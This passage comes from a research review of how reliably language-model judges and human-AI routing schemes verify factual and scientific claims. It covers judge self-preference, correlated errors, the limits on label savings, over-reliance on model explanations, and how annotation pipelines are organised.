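For a team that wants correct verdicts, the 34% is as worrying as the 20 points. Using a judge from another company would remove the self-preference, but that judge might be just as bad at recognising wrong answers.

### Judges that cannot answer the question

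Krumdick and colleagues tested whether a model can grade answers to questions it can't answer itself. Finance professionals wrote 160 difficult questions, such as how to account for a leased telephone system, and provided reference answers. The researchers added 40 questions from MT-Bench with corrected reference answers. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each of the 1,200 answers right or wrong without help from chatbots. Five of the models then served as judges.

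In one test, GPT-4o had to choose between a right answer and a wrong one, using its own answer to the question as a reference. Its agreement with the human verdicts, measured by kappa, was 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly but 0.16 on questions it had got wrong, where a check would have been most useful.

A correct reference answer helped a great deal. The next table gives the kappa on questions that GPT-4o could answer, depending on the reference in the judge's prompt:

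| Reference answer | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Written by an expert | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o, verified as correct | 0.61 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Deliberately wrong | 0.21 |

Giving the judge a wrong reference answer was worse than giving it none, so using a model's answers as references without verifying them can make grading less accurate. But verified answers from GPT-4o worked nearly as well as expert ones. Experts took about an hour to write, clean and verify each question and its reference, and checking a model's draft should usually take less time. Even the small Qwen 2.5 7B could judge better with an expert's reference than GPT-4o could without one.

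These results probably slightly overstate the benefit of references. The human annotators saw the expert answers while grading, so a judge given the same answers would agree with them more often even where an expert answer was wrong. Questions that GPT-4o answers incorrectly may also be harder for people to grade, although the researchers left out the 14% of answers on which the annotators reached no clear verdict.

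GPT-4o answered only 68.1% of the finance set correctly, so newer models would answer many more of these questions. The same weakness should still appear with harder questions, which are common among scientific claims. In law, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) similarly tested models on a Polish legal qualifying exam and found that a model's grades differed substantially from those of the human examiners.

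### When two judges make the same mistakes

Teams often use a second judge and trust the verdicts on which both agree. How much that helps depends on how often the two are wrong on the same claims. Suppose two judges label claims "supported" or "not supported", and each is right 85% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of claims, and about 3% of the verdicts they agree on are wrong. If both are wrong on 10% of claims instead, about 11% of the verdicts they agree on are wrong.

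| | Independent errors | Wrong together on 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72.25% | 80% |
| Both wrong | 2.25% | 10% |
| They disagree | 25.5% | 10% |
| Accuracy when they agree | 97% | 89% |

The second pair agrees on a wrong verdict for more than four times as many claims as the independent pair. It also agrees more often overall, on 90% of claims compared with 74.5%, so a team that looked only at agreement would choose the worse pair.

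Goel and colleagues measure this overlap with a version of kappa. In its simplest form, it compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with what their accuracies alone would predict:

overlap = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.61

Independent judges would score 0. For questions with more than two options, the full measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and also uses the probability each model assigns to every option.

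They then had nine judges grade answers from a range of models to 8,707 hard questions, without access to the correct answers. Judges gave higher grades to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was 41% accurate and Llama-3.1-70B was 51% accurate, so the judge ranked them in the wrong order and greatly overrated both. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, similarity still correlated with grades for all nine judges, at 0.35 to 0.65.

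Models also seem to make more similar mistakes as they improve. Among 130 models, the mistakes of the more accurate ones overlapped more, even between models from different companies. If this continues, agreement between models will be weaker evidence that they are right, while their errors will become harder for people to spot.

Faulty answer keys could explain some of this trend. When the key is wrong, good models will often all give the correct answer and be marked wrong, which looks like a shared mistake. As models improve, the key causes a larger share of their apparent errors. The models tested also date from 2024 or earlier, and multiple-choice questions are a poor substitute for claims that take a long search to check. The medical study used much newer models, and its judges ranked answers from their own company's models 1.27 positions higher than outside judges did. But half of those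 answers were the judge's own, so this doesn't show how judges rank answers from other models made by the same company.

### How many human labels a judge can save

An uncorrected judge can add noise, but it may also penalise a system for being more accurate than the judge. Suppose a judge answers 84% of yes-or-no questions correctly and grades other systems by comparing their answers with its own. One system gets all of those questions right and half of the rest, so it is 92% accurate. It makes the same mistakes as the judge on the remaining 8%, so its grade is also 92%. A perfect system disagrees with the judge on 16% of questions, so its grade is 84%. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) demonstrate this effect in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, using GPT-4 to judge Claude Sonnet and hypothetical versions of Sonnet with some wrong answers corrected.

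Prediction-powered inference and similar methods can remove such a bias with the help of a human sample. Dorner and colleagues ask how many human labels this saves. They consider a team that wants to know how often a system is right, and they assume that:

- people and the judge both mark each output right or wrong;
- people mark a random sample, and their marks are correct;
- the correction is unbiased, which means its errors average out to zero;
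- the judge's marks are correct no more often than the system's outputs are, though at least half the time.

They prove that no method can then do better than a team with twice as many human labels and no judge, even if the judge marks an unlimited number of outputs. The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's marks and the human ones:

value of each human label = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

Under their assumptions ρ² is at most ½, which gives a factor of at most 2.

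If a system and its judge are each right 90% of the time, then out of 100 outputs the judge might miss five of the system's ten errors and reject five correct outputs. Only half of its ten rejections are then right. This gives a ρ² of about 0.20, so 200 human labels are as informative as 250 would be without the judge, a factor of 1.25. The factor is at most 1.8, when the judge catches all ten errors and wrongly rejects ten correct outputs. When a system makes few errors, a judge that is no more accurate makes at least as many mistakes of its own, which makes its rejections much less informative.

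In tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot conversations, using a model as a judge reduced the number of human labels needed by less than a factor of two, and often by much less, unless a leading model judged a far weaker one. The reduction was slightly larger when the judge's probabilities replaced its yes-or-no marks.

The limit of 2 doesn't hold when the judge is more accurate than the system it judges. If the judge makes half as many mistakes, the limit rises to 4. In scientific claim checking, the judge may well be the more accurate of the two. In Huang and colleagues' study, 27% of ordinary claims in AI-written reports were unsupported, while the checker misjudged 17% of the test claims. But a higher limit doesn't guarantee a larger saving in human labels. With the checker's published precision and recall, the formula gives a factor of about 1.7 for such reports, or 2.1 when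 the checker runs on GPT-5. A team that now needs 200 human labels would still need about 100.

Two other exceptions matter less. Sampling different kinds of question separately can save slightly more, though Dorner and colleagues rarely found a large difference. Methods that accept some bias, such as Shen and colleagues' limits on a judge's error rates, also fall outside the theorem. The theorem concerns only averages, so a team can't use it to decide which individual verdicts to accept without a human check.

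### Replies to the circularity argument

Defenders of model judges have several good replies, but each answers only part of the argument.

**Checking can be easier than producing.** A mathematician can follow a proof she could not have found, and comparing a number with a table takes seconds. When checking is easier, a model can catch mistakes in its own output or a related model's, and the theorem's limit may not apply. The team still has to show that checking is easier for its judge and its claims, so the regress remains. Krumdick and colleagues' results suggest that checking often isn't easier. It may even be harder for claims about a whole literature, because a writer needs only one source, while a checker must make sure no equally good source disagrees.

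**The judge may have evidence that the writer lacked.** *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines a model judge as a function of both the text and the context supplied with it. Giving a model the cited paper can therefore turn it from a poor judge into a good one, as Kumar and colleagues found. Supplying the source is the best answer to worries about a model grading itself or a related model, because the verdict no longer has to depend on what the models remember. This works less well when the judge finds its own evidence, since a model that was misled by a passage while writing may choose the same passage again while judging.

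Giving the judge evidence also makes the regress easier to deal with. The team then only needs to know how well the judge compares a claim with a passage, and people are good at checking that. The experts in *SCIVER*, who could see the evidence, nearly always agreed, so a small human sample can provide reasonably reliable reference labels.

Ansari and colleagues recommend panels that mix model families, which is a sensible defence against self-preference because no single judge's bias decides the result. Mixing helps less when judges make the same errors. A majority vote of three judges who are each 85% accurate is right 94% of the time if their errors are independent. If all three are wrong together on 10% of claims and their other errors are independent, the vote is right about 89% of the time, and adding more judges that are wrong on those same claims can never raise that above 90%.

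Real panels are somewhere in between. In Litvak's test of AI peer review, the eleven systems together missed seven of the 100 planted errors, far fewer than the best one missed alone. But if they had missed errors independently, fewer than one error would be expected to escape them all. Models from different companies also share some preferences. In the medical study, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average. Useful detail may justify part of this difference, but if the judges simply favor long answers, a mixed panel will favor them too.

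**Consistency tests need no reference labels.** If a judge accepts both a claim and its negation, at least one verdict is wrong. A judge that does this for 10% of claims must be wrong in at least 5% of all its verdicts on the claims and their negations. In a similar check, Krumdick and colleagues showed judges each pair of answers in both orders and counted a changed choice as a tie.

Consistency tests are the only reply that gives any information about accuracy without reference labels, so they partly break the regress. But they can only show that a judge is bad, because a judge, or even a whole panel, that always mistakes correlation for causation can be perfectly consistent. The tests are therefore useful as a cheap first screen before a team spends money on human labels.

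Human labels also depend on fallible judges. The argument works just as well if "person" replaces "model" in its third step. Krumdick and colleagues' three annotators all agreed on only 54% of the answers, even with an expert's solution in front of them. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* raises the possibility that human annotations are no longer a reliable standard in some settings.

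Human verdicts are still valuable because people and models tend to make different mistakes, but this difference may be shrinking. Models learn from human writing and ratings. Goel and colleagues also cite image recognition research in which models trained on more data made mistakes that were more similar to people's.

We can avoid this circularity only with labels that don't depend on anyone's verdict, or that depend on one that is very easy to get right. The labels for Huang and colleagues' planted errors come close, because the researchers knew what they had changed. Researchers can use such claims to test people and models by the same standard. But these tests cover only errors that somebody thought to plant, and a judge that catches swapped citations may still miss a flawed experiment.

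## Which claims go to a person, and what that person is shown

Few teams can afford to have people check every verdict a model gives, so they have to choose which claims people check and how much of the model's work those people see. Nearly all the evidence on these choices comes from general fact-checking, in which crowd workers judge facts that anyone could look up.

One way to choose is confidence-based routing, which accepts the model's verdict when its confidence is high and sends the other claims to people. The combination can be more accurate than either alone, but only if people do better than the model on the claims they receive.

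### Sending the doubtful claims to people

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested routing on 1,918 sentences that Gemini had written for users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical sentence says that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilizers for algae. Three raters trained in fact-checking marked each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority verdict became the reference label.

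The checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that learned from human demonstrations of fact-checking. It followed the usual steps, including splitting the sentence, searching the web and giving a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted outputs, which left about 33. They took the most common verdict among these, and the confidence is the share of runs that gave it. If 20 of 33 runs give "accurate", for example, the confidence is 0.61. With only two possible verdicts, confidence can't fall below 0.5.

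The confidence score measures how consistent the model is across runs. If the model makes the same mistake in every run, its confidence is 1, so routing will never send that claim to a person. In this study, however, the model was more accurate when its confidence was higher.

The human verdicts came from 475 crowd workers, who could search the web but had no help from the checker. Individually they were right 75.1% of the time. A majority vote of five or six workers was right 80.6% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the model. (An appendix gives the majority vote as 84.7%, which is still below the model.) People did better only on sentences where the model was unsure, and a cut-off of 0.62 gave one of the best results:

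| Model's confidence | Sentences | Model right | People right (majority vote) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 1,513 (92.4%) | not used |
| 0.62 or below | 280 | 169 (60.5%) | 200 (71.3%) |

Taking the model's verdicts from the first row and the people's from the second gives 1,713 correct verdicts out of 1,918, or 89.3%. The model alone got 1,682. The gain depends on two numbers:

gain = share of claims sent to people × (people's accuracy on them − model's accuracy on them)

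Here the gain is 0.146 × (0.713 − 0.605) = 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points. That is modest, but people had to check only 15% of the sentences. Routing leaves the 125 wrong verdicts in the first row uncorrected, so overall accuracy would have reached only 93.5% even if people had judged every routed sentence correctly.

Jain and colleagues chose the cut-off using the same sentences they report results on, so 89.3% is slightly optimistic. The result probably wasn't just luck, since a range of cut-offs below 0.74 also beat the model.

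The reference labels are a more serious concern, because people produced them too. If a label is wrong, and the crowd workers made the same mistake while the model was right, correcting the label takes one point from the people and gives one to the model. Correcting 16 such labels, under 6% of the 280, would erase the people's lead of 31. Huang and colleagues found faulty labels for about 6% of the SciFact claims they tested, and labels are probably least reliable on the sentences that are hardest to check. Wrong labels could also have lowered the people's score, so the true lead may be larger or smaller.

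### Explanations that convince people of the wrong answer

Showing the model's explanation to the people who receive the doubtful claims can lead to over-reliance, even though it is the obvious way to help them. They may then accept the model's verdict when it is wrong and do worse than they would without help.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested how the material people are shown affects their judgment of claims, using 80 crowd workers and GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. The claims came from a game in which players write statements about Wikipedia articles to fool each other. Each participant judged 20 claims, half of them true. One group saw only the claims, another also saw ten Wikipedia passages for each, and a third saw GPT-3.5's verdict and explanation based on those passages.

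| Shown to participants | GPT-3.5 right | GPT-3.5 wrong | All claims | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 59% | – |
| Claim and passages | 79% | 54% | 73% | 2.5 |
| Claim and explanation | 87% | 35% | 74% | 1.0 |

Overall, explanations were as useful as passages and took people less than half as long. But when GPT-3.5 was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who saw only the claim. They spent about as long on these claims as on the others, so they don't seem to have noticed a problem. Many said the explanations looked convincing because they quoted the passages, even where the quotes or the reasoning were wrong.

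Si and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 generate arguments for and against each claim. One claim was that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet had more than 13 moons. The argument against it was that proposals for future missions proved more than one spacecraft had been there, and that Neptune's 14 moons contradicted "more than 13". Seeing both sides reduced over-reliance, but people were no more accurate than those who read only the passages. Showing the passages with a single explanation was no better than showing the passages alone.

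GPT-3.5 was right on only 78% of these claims, and current models make far fewer mistakes of this kind. But people may be no better at spotting the mistakes that remain, and routing is designed to send people the claims the model is most likely to get wrong.

### Ten ways to show the model's work

Jain and colleagues next tested what people should see when they check those claims. They divided crowd workers into ten separate groups of about 72. One group worked without help, and the other nine saw different parts of the checker's output:

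- **Search results:** the checker's queries, with links and short extracts from the pages it found.
- **Evidence:** the quotes it had selected, copied word for word from those pages. Raters who saw the evidence also saw the search results.
- **Reasoning:** the smaller claims in the sentence, with an explanation of how the evidence bears on each.
- **Verdicts:** "accurate" or "inaccurate" for the whole sentence and, if the reasoning was shown, for each smaller claim.
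- **Confidence:** a label such as "low" and a percentage.

One of the nine groups saw two complete outputs side by side, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. The next table gives the average accuracy of individual raters on the 280 doubtful sentences. The 71.3% in its first row is unrelated to the identical figure for the majority vote.

| Shown to raters | Model right | Model wrong | All 280 |
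|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence only | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | no clear change | no clear change | 68.7% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |
| Two opposed arguments | no clear change | no clear change | 64.9% |

The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row and is not itself published. Raters who saw the model's reasoning and verdicts did best when the model was right, but did worse than chance when it was wrong. Only the display with search results and evidence helped when the model was right without doing harm when it was wrong. A model that reaches the wrong verdict may still have found good sources, and a person who reads them without seeing the verdict can reach the right one.

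Showing raters the model's verdict with a confidence score caused statistically clear harm, while showing the verdict alone did not. The model's confidence was 62% or less on all of these sentences, so raters could see that it was unsure, yet many followed its verdicts despite several warnings that the information could be misleading. When Jain and colleagues offered to double raters' hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy, those who saw the model's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse than unaided raters on the sentences the model got wrong.

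Showing the two opposed arguments caused no over-reliance, but it didn't help either. A better version might work, because this display had twice as much text as any other display and nobody had trained the model to argue both sides.

If the fuller display had the same effects for every sentence, showing people the model's reasoning and verdict would be the best option for almost no claims. It would lead to more accurate judgments than the evidence display wherever the model is right more than about 74% of the time. But above about 76%, the model alone would be more accurate than an individual rater using either display.

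The harm from showing reasoning with verdicts is well established in this study, since chance alone would produce a drop that large less than once in a thousand tries. The benefit of the evidence display is less certain. Its p-value was 0.023, and if none of the nine displays had any effect, the chance of at least one result that strong would be nearly one in five. Raters were also slower with every display than with no help, so any gain in accuracy would take extra working time.

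Other research suggests that people want to see the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 crowd workers to decide whether to accept a model's verdict on claims from fact-checking websites or do more research. Two source documents were one click away on the same screen. Participants most often named these documents as the most useful information, whether the model was right or wrong and whether or not they also saw an explanation.

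In pilot sessions, Warren and colleagues asked people to judge the claims themselves, but the participants mostly read the documents and ignored the model. The researchers then changed the question to draw attention to the model's verdict, and people still relied on the documents. Information that people call useful may not make their judgments more accurate, but they do seem to read sources shown on the screen. In an earlier study that Warren and colleagues describe, people who had to follow links to outside sources did so only 22–28% of the time.

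### What changes with practice

To see how much the evidence display could add to routing, Jain and colleagues showed it to 264 people and again took a majority vote. The vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 doubtful sentences, which raised combined accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%.

That two-point rise may have little to do with the display. Anyone from the earlier rounds could take part again, so this group had more practice than the unaided raters in the comparison. A later round of experiments tested experienced raters with and without help. Unaided individuals were now right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%, and on 74.1% of the doubtful ones. The combined results, with the same cut-off of 0.62 and majority votes, were:

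| Shown to experienced raters | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sentence only | 90.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 90.5% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

The evidence display no longer made a measurable difference, and the fullest display lowered individual raters' accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Presumably, experienced raters had learned to find good sources themselves, so the model's selection of sources added little, but its verdicts could still mislead them.

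Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may partly explain the 91.3%. Routing still beat the model alone by 2.6 points when the raters were experienced and unaided. A team with skilled annotators should therefore expect to gain more from choosing which claims to send them than from showing them the model's work, and it should repeat the comparison as the annotators improve.

### A wider test with almost no gain

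Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried routing on a much wider range of questions and found almost no benefit. Jain led this project as well as the first study, so the result doesn't come from a rival team. They used GPT-5-mini and answers from 420 crowd workers. On 952 test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time and a majority vote of people 49.9%. The best routing rules reached 69.3%, which is 0.4 points, or four questions, better than the model alone.

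People were right and the model wrong on about 85 questions (8.9%). A perfect routing rule would have sent these questions to people and the rest to the model, reaching 77.8% accuracy. The actual rules were far less accurate.

The knowledge and factuality tasks are the most relevant to checking claims. The last column gives the result of a rule that accepts a person's answer only when the person is confident and the model isn't.

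| Task | Test questions | People | Model | With routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 180 | 81.7% | 98.3% | not tested |
| FACTS Search (questions for web search) | 180 | 69.4% | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 88 | 44.3% | 68.2% | 69.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 88 | 12.5% | 19.3% | 19.3% |

On FACTS Search, the task most like the one in the Google DeepMind study, routing gained 1.6 points, the same as in that study. The two results therefore conflict less than the overall figures suggest, although 1.6 points on FACTS Search is only three questions. The fourth question gained was in GPQA Diamond. Xu and colleagues left SimpleQA Verified out of the routing tests and the overall figures because it was too easy for the model.

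The studies differ mainly in how well people did on the questions where the model was least sure. In the Google DeepMind study, people beat the model on these questions by about 11 points. Xu and colleagues picked out the 122 test questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident relative to other questions of the same type. The model got 37.7% of them right and people got 35.2%, so sending all of them to people would have lowered the overall accuracy.

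A team can use a model's confidence to find questions it is likely to get wrong, but not to predict whether crowd workers will get them right. The 122 questions included 11 specialist questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and neither the model nor the majority of people got any of them right. On the 20 questions from FACTS Search, which people could look up, they got nine right and the model got six.

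The model's confidence was also a poorer guide to whether its answers were right in the wider study, where it was often about as high for wrong answers as for right ones. Xu and colleagues let participants use AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them entirely, which may have made people's mistakes more like the model's. They also set their cut-offs on separate questions, which is stricter than the earlier study's method.

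The study was too small to reliably detect a gain of 0.4 points. Xu and colleagues estimate the chance at only 5.4%, so the true gain could be zero or somewhat larger.

Confidence may not be the best guide to which claims people should check. Xu and colleagues looked at the 12 FACTS Search questions that people got right and the model got wrong. All 12 needed only one simple lookup, such as finding the oldest film that Catherine Deneuve produced. The model did better when a question linked several facts, such as who won the presidential election in the year Nancy Pelosi was born. Choosing claims by both confidence and the number of steps might work better, but nobody has tested this.

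### Offering two answers, or splitting the question

Xu and colleagues also tried two ways of helping people with the low-confidence questions. In one, people saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. This raised individuals' average accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. Most of the improvement came on questions the model had answered correctly, where accuracy rose by 17.4 points. On questions the model had answered incorrectly, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance.

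Xu and colleagues describe this as over-reliance, and 61% of participants adopted one of the model's suggestions when its answer was wrong. But people did no worse on these questions than without help, so it isn't over-reliance in Jain and colleagues' stricter sense. The method mostly gives people information the model already has, so their answers improve but they aren't much use as a check on the model.

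The results for FACTS Search are less encouraging. On eight of 30 low-confidence questions, the majority was right without help but wrong after seeing two incorrect suggestions. A correct suggestion fixed a wrong majority answer on only one question. Participants also tended to settle on the first suggestion and dismiss the second, even when the second was right.

The other method splits each question into subtasks. The model answers each one and reports its confidence, and people have to answer those on which its confidence is below 0.8. The model then combines all the answers into a final one. The results varied widely between tasks, though the numbers are tiny:

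| Low-confidence questions | People alone | Model alone | With subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (20) | 9 right | 6 right | 11 right |
| GPQA Diamond (12) | 6 right | 4 right | 1 right |
| Humanity's Last Exam (11) | 0 right | 0 right | 2 right |

Splitting suits questions that are chains of separate lookups. People handled nearly half of the subtasks on FACTS Search, and each was something they could search for. Many GPQA Diamond questions instead require a chemist to consider several constraints at once, such as the symmetry of a molecule and how it could be made. On some of these, the model was confident in all its subtask answers and sent none to people, yet the final answer was wrong. (The correct option in GPQA Diamond was always listed first, which Xu and colleagues think made little difference.)

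Some scientific claims, such as "The trial enrolled 245 patients and lasted a year", can be split into facts that a person can look up separately. The claim that the trial's design justifies its conclusion about cause and effect can't be split this way, and trying to split it may hide a flaw in the reasoning from the person who could have caught it.

### Tracing a scientific claim to its sources

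An evidence display for scientific claims has to show more than a quote, because a sentence from a paper can mean something different in context. Tan, Li and Gahegan (2026), in *SciTrue*, present a tool that supplies some of this context. The user enters a claim, and the tool searches Semantic Scholar, an index of over 214 million papers. GPT-4o reads up to 15 of them, writes a summary with a verdict and splits the summary into smaller claims. For each of these, the user can see:

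- the sentence in the paper that supports or contradicts it, and the paragraph around that sentence;
- whether the sentence is a main finding, background information or a limitation;
- conditions on the result, such as a small sample or a study in mice;
- the authors, journal and citation count, with a link to the paper.

This would help with common mistakes in scientific claims. For example, a paper's introduction may repeat an older finding that the paper's own results contradict, and a quote from the introduction would then be accurate but misleading.

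Tan and colleagues tested the tool on 60 claims that language models had written, such as "School uniforms reduce bullying and misbehaviour." Two annotators with science degrees checked five sources per claim for SciTrue and for two general search tools:

| What annotators checked | SciTrue | GPT-4o with search | Perplexity Sonar Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cited article contains the statement | 96.7% | 74.8% | 81.0% |
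| Context and assumptions are correct | 95.3% | 54.8% | 51.4% |

The scoring rules exaggerate the gap in the second row. If an article didn't contain the statement, the form automatically marked its context wrong too. If the summary's sources couldn't be traced, everything for that claim counted as wrong. SciTrue's builders also designed the test. Even so, the first row suggests that a tool restricted to research papers can link claims to sources much more reliably than a general search tool.

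The test measured whether the links were accurate, not whether they helped anyone judge a claim. SciTrue also shows its verdict and a short justification next to the evidence, the kind of combination that misled raters in the Google DeepMind study. One remedy is a technique Warren and colleagues describe called cognitive forcing, which makes people commit to an answer before they see the system's. SciTrue could hide its verdict and summary until the user had read the sources and given their own verdict. This change would fit the aim of Tan and colleagues, who present the tool as support for expert judgment, not a replacement for it.

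### Specialists and missing evidence

None of these experiments tested specialists on scientific claims in their own field. An evidence display may help specialists more than it helped experienced crowd workers. Specialists did badly in Huang and colleagues' study, where they had to find the evidence themselves, and well in *SCIVER*, where it was on the screen. Finding the right passage in a large technical literature also takes far longer than looking up a fact about algae, so specialists may need more practice before they can do without the display. But a specialist who checks a claim by reading a model's written rationale may be misled much as the crowd workers were.

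Routing may also work less well in science. When no good study exists, a model's verdict may change from run to run. Its confidence is then low, so the claim goes to a specialist, who can only answer "inconclusive". Jain and colleagues reduced all verdicts to accurate or inaccurate, and they counted raters as wrong for saying they couldn't confidently assess a sentence. A team checking scientific claims would need to count "inconclusive" as correct where it applies. It would also help to separate claims with conflicting evidence from claims with no evidence before sending them on, since a specialist's time is much better spent on the first kind.

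## How a human checking process is organised

A team that uses people to check claims has to decide who the checkers are, which claims they see, what rules they follow and what happens when they disagree. Researchers rarely test these decisions one at a time, so most of the evidence comes from how they built their test collections and what went wrong.

### Choosing the claims

Annotators should not receive sentences that state no checkable fact, because they will give a verdict anyway. ExpertQA labels some such sentences, including one suggesting that the user narrow down a question. Huang and colleagues examined 90 ExpertQA sentences on which their checker disagreed with the label, and judged 14 of them uncheckable. Their own rules exclude headings, plans, opinions, research questions and speculation.

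A purely random sample would waste expert time on trivial claims. To avoid this, Huang and colleagues rate each claim's importance from 1 to 5 and set a quota for each level. Their example quotas would fill a batch of 40 with 16 claims from the top level, 14 from the next, then eight, two and none. Within a level, claims that an automatic checker rejected are more likely to be picked:

chance of being picked = the claim's weight / total weight of all claims at that level

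Each accepted claim has a weight of 1, and each rejected claim has a higher weight. For example, if a level contains 24 accepted claims and 6 rejected claims with a weight of 3 each, the rejected claims make up 20% of the level, but the first claim picked has a 43% chance (18/42) of being a rejected one.

Experts find more errors per hour this way, but the sample no longer represents the report. The share of ordinary claims found unsupported in this study, 27%, is therefore probably higher than the share in a whole report.

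In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had annotators judge whether a model's answer to a reasoning problem matches a reference answer, which is simpler than checking a scientific claim. To find difficult cases for the harder of two datasets, they picked 2,000 answers on which five models had split three to two. They kept only 1,000 after annotation, so disagreement between models seems to turn up unusable cases as well as hard ones. Selecting by disagreement also misses any answer that all five models misjudge.

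*SciDocBench* (Wu, Liu et al., 2026) used a similar filter for 124 questions about scientific papers, dropping any question that four leading models all answered correctly. Such filters tend to keep faulty questions, as happened with Humanity's Last Exam. When all four models fail, *SciDocBench* therefore requires independent confirmation that the paper contains enough evidence and that the answer is stable.

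### Finding people who know the field

An annotator from a neighbouring specialty may not notice that a claim is out of date or credits the wrong paper. Huang and colleagues chose annotators who had published in the area, but warn that someone who has moved to a new topic may not know the latest papers on the old one.

A paper's authors know it best, but few of them will check claims about it. *SCIENCEMETER* (2025) is a study of how well language models absorb new research. For 500 computer science papers, the researchers emailed the first author, and 43 replied, even though the researchers had tried to make the task easy. GPT-4o had drafted two claims per paper, one the paper supports and one it doesn't, and the authors only had to accept or edit them.

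The authors accepted 38 of the 43 supported claims but only 29 of the 43 unsupported ones. PhD students who read the titles and abstracts of other papers in the same collection had been less critical. In computer science, they agreed that 90% of the "unsupported" drafts were unsupported, while the authors accepted 67%. Authors know the rest of the paper, which could explain much of the difference. But some authors may have edited drafts that were already acceptable, and the few who replied may be unusually careful.

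### Rules and training

Annotators need labelling rules so that people who read the evidence the same way give the same verdict. The rules have to cover sentences that are partly right, as Huang and colleagues' rules do. Huang and colleagues use "inconclusive" for both missing and conflicting evidence, so a team that wants to treat these differently needs another label.

The way partial answers are scored can greatly change how often a human and a model agree. Wu and colleagues had an expert grade 100 model answers as wrong (0), partly right (0.5) or right (1), and the grades matched those of a model judge 92% of the time. When they split the scores into only two grades at 0.5, agreement fell to 70%, because the model judge could also give scores between the expert's three values. If the expert gave an answer 0.5 and the model gave it 0.4, both judged it partly right, but their scores fell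 on opposite sides of the cut.

Training catches misunderstandings of the rules before they affect the labels. Yan and colleagues gave their annotators an hour of video training and kept the written instructions on the labelling screen. Huang and colleagues used a short practice task on general claims.

Teams also have to decide whether to show annotators a draft label. Yan and colleagues showed one for their easier dataset and hid it for the harder one. Hiding it was sensible because people often accept a label they are shown even when it is wrong. Llama 3.3 70B, which drafted the labels, later scored 83% on the easier dataset and 55% on the harder one, where labelling every answer wrong would have scored 71%. The 83% may be too high because the annotators had seen the model's draft labels.

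### Recording the evidence

Wu and colleagues require the person who writes a question to record where in the paper the answer can be confirmed, such as a page, table or equation, so that others can check the label later without redoing the work. Their system stores this location with the question, the answer, the identities of the writer and reviewer, and the reviewer's decision. It also stores a digital fingerprint of the PDF, which changes if the file changes, so nobody can accidentally substitute a later version of the paper.

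These records make disputes much easier to settle. SciFact stores the sentences behind each label, so Huang and colleagues could tell that 12 labels their checker disputed did not follow from the abstract. ExpertQA and another collection, Factcheck-Bench, store no such evidence for individual claims, and many disputes about their labels had no conclusive answer. However, annotators can't justify a verdict of "inconclusive" with a page number; they would have to record where they searched.

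### Measuring accuracy and settling disputes

Hidden test claims show whether annotators are missing errors while there is still time to correct the problem. Relabelling measures how consistent annotators are. About a month after the main work, Huang and colleagues had their experts label the ordinary claims again, and 92.7% of the verdicts matched the earlier ones. This doesn't show that the verdicts were correct, because the experts could have repeated their mistakes, and they could see the verdicts of several automatic checkers as they worked.

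In Wu and colleagues' process, someone other than the writer reviews each question and can catch mistakes the writer missed. The reviewer checks that the paper answers the question, that the wording is clear, that the reference answer is correct and that at least one of the four models answered the question incorrectly, then accepts the question, returns it for revision or rejects it. But the reviewer sees the answer and its location from the start, which may lead them to misread the paper in the same way the writer did.

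In blind double labelling, two people give verdicts without seeing each other's. Yan and colleagues assigned every answer to at least two annotators from a team of four students and recent graduates. If the annotators disagreed, a PhD student who could see both labels decided. One PhD student handled disputes about mathematics and another handled logic, so the deciding vote was less likely to come from someone who didn't know the subject.

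Annotators could also skip an answer or mark it as unsuitable. This keeps guesses out of the data but probably makes the finished collection cleaner than the material people check in real work. On the easier dataset, both annotators saw the same draft label, so if they agreed on a wrong verdict, they may both have copied it from that label.

### Audit-then-Score

Huang and colleagues concluded that double labelling was impractical for deep research reports because so few people are qualified to check any one report. Their alternative, Audit-then-Score, treats every reference label as provisional:

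1. Experts give each claim a label and a written rationale.
2. A model-based checker, called the challenger, judges all the claims.
3. Where its verdict differs from the current label, it must submit its own verdict and rationale, with evidence.
4. An auditor compares the two rationales and accepts the change if the challenger's has better evidence or reasoning.
5. The accepted changes produce a new version of the labels.
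6. The researchers score the challenger against that new version.

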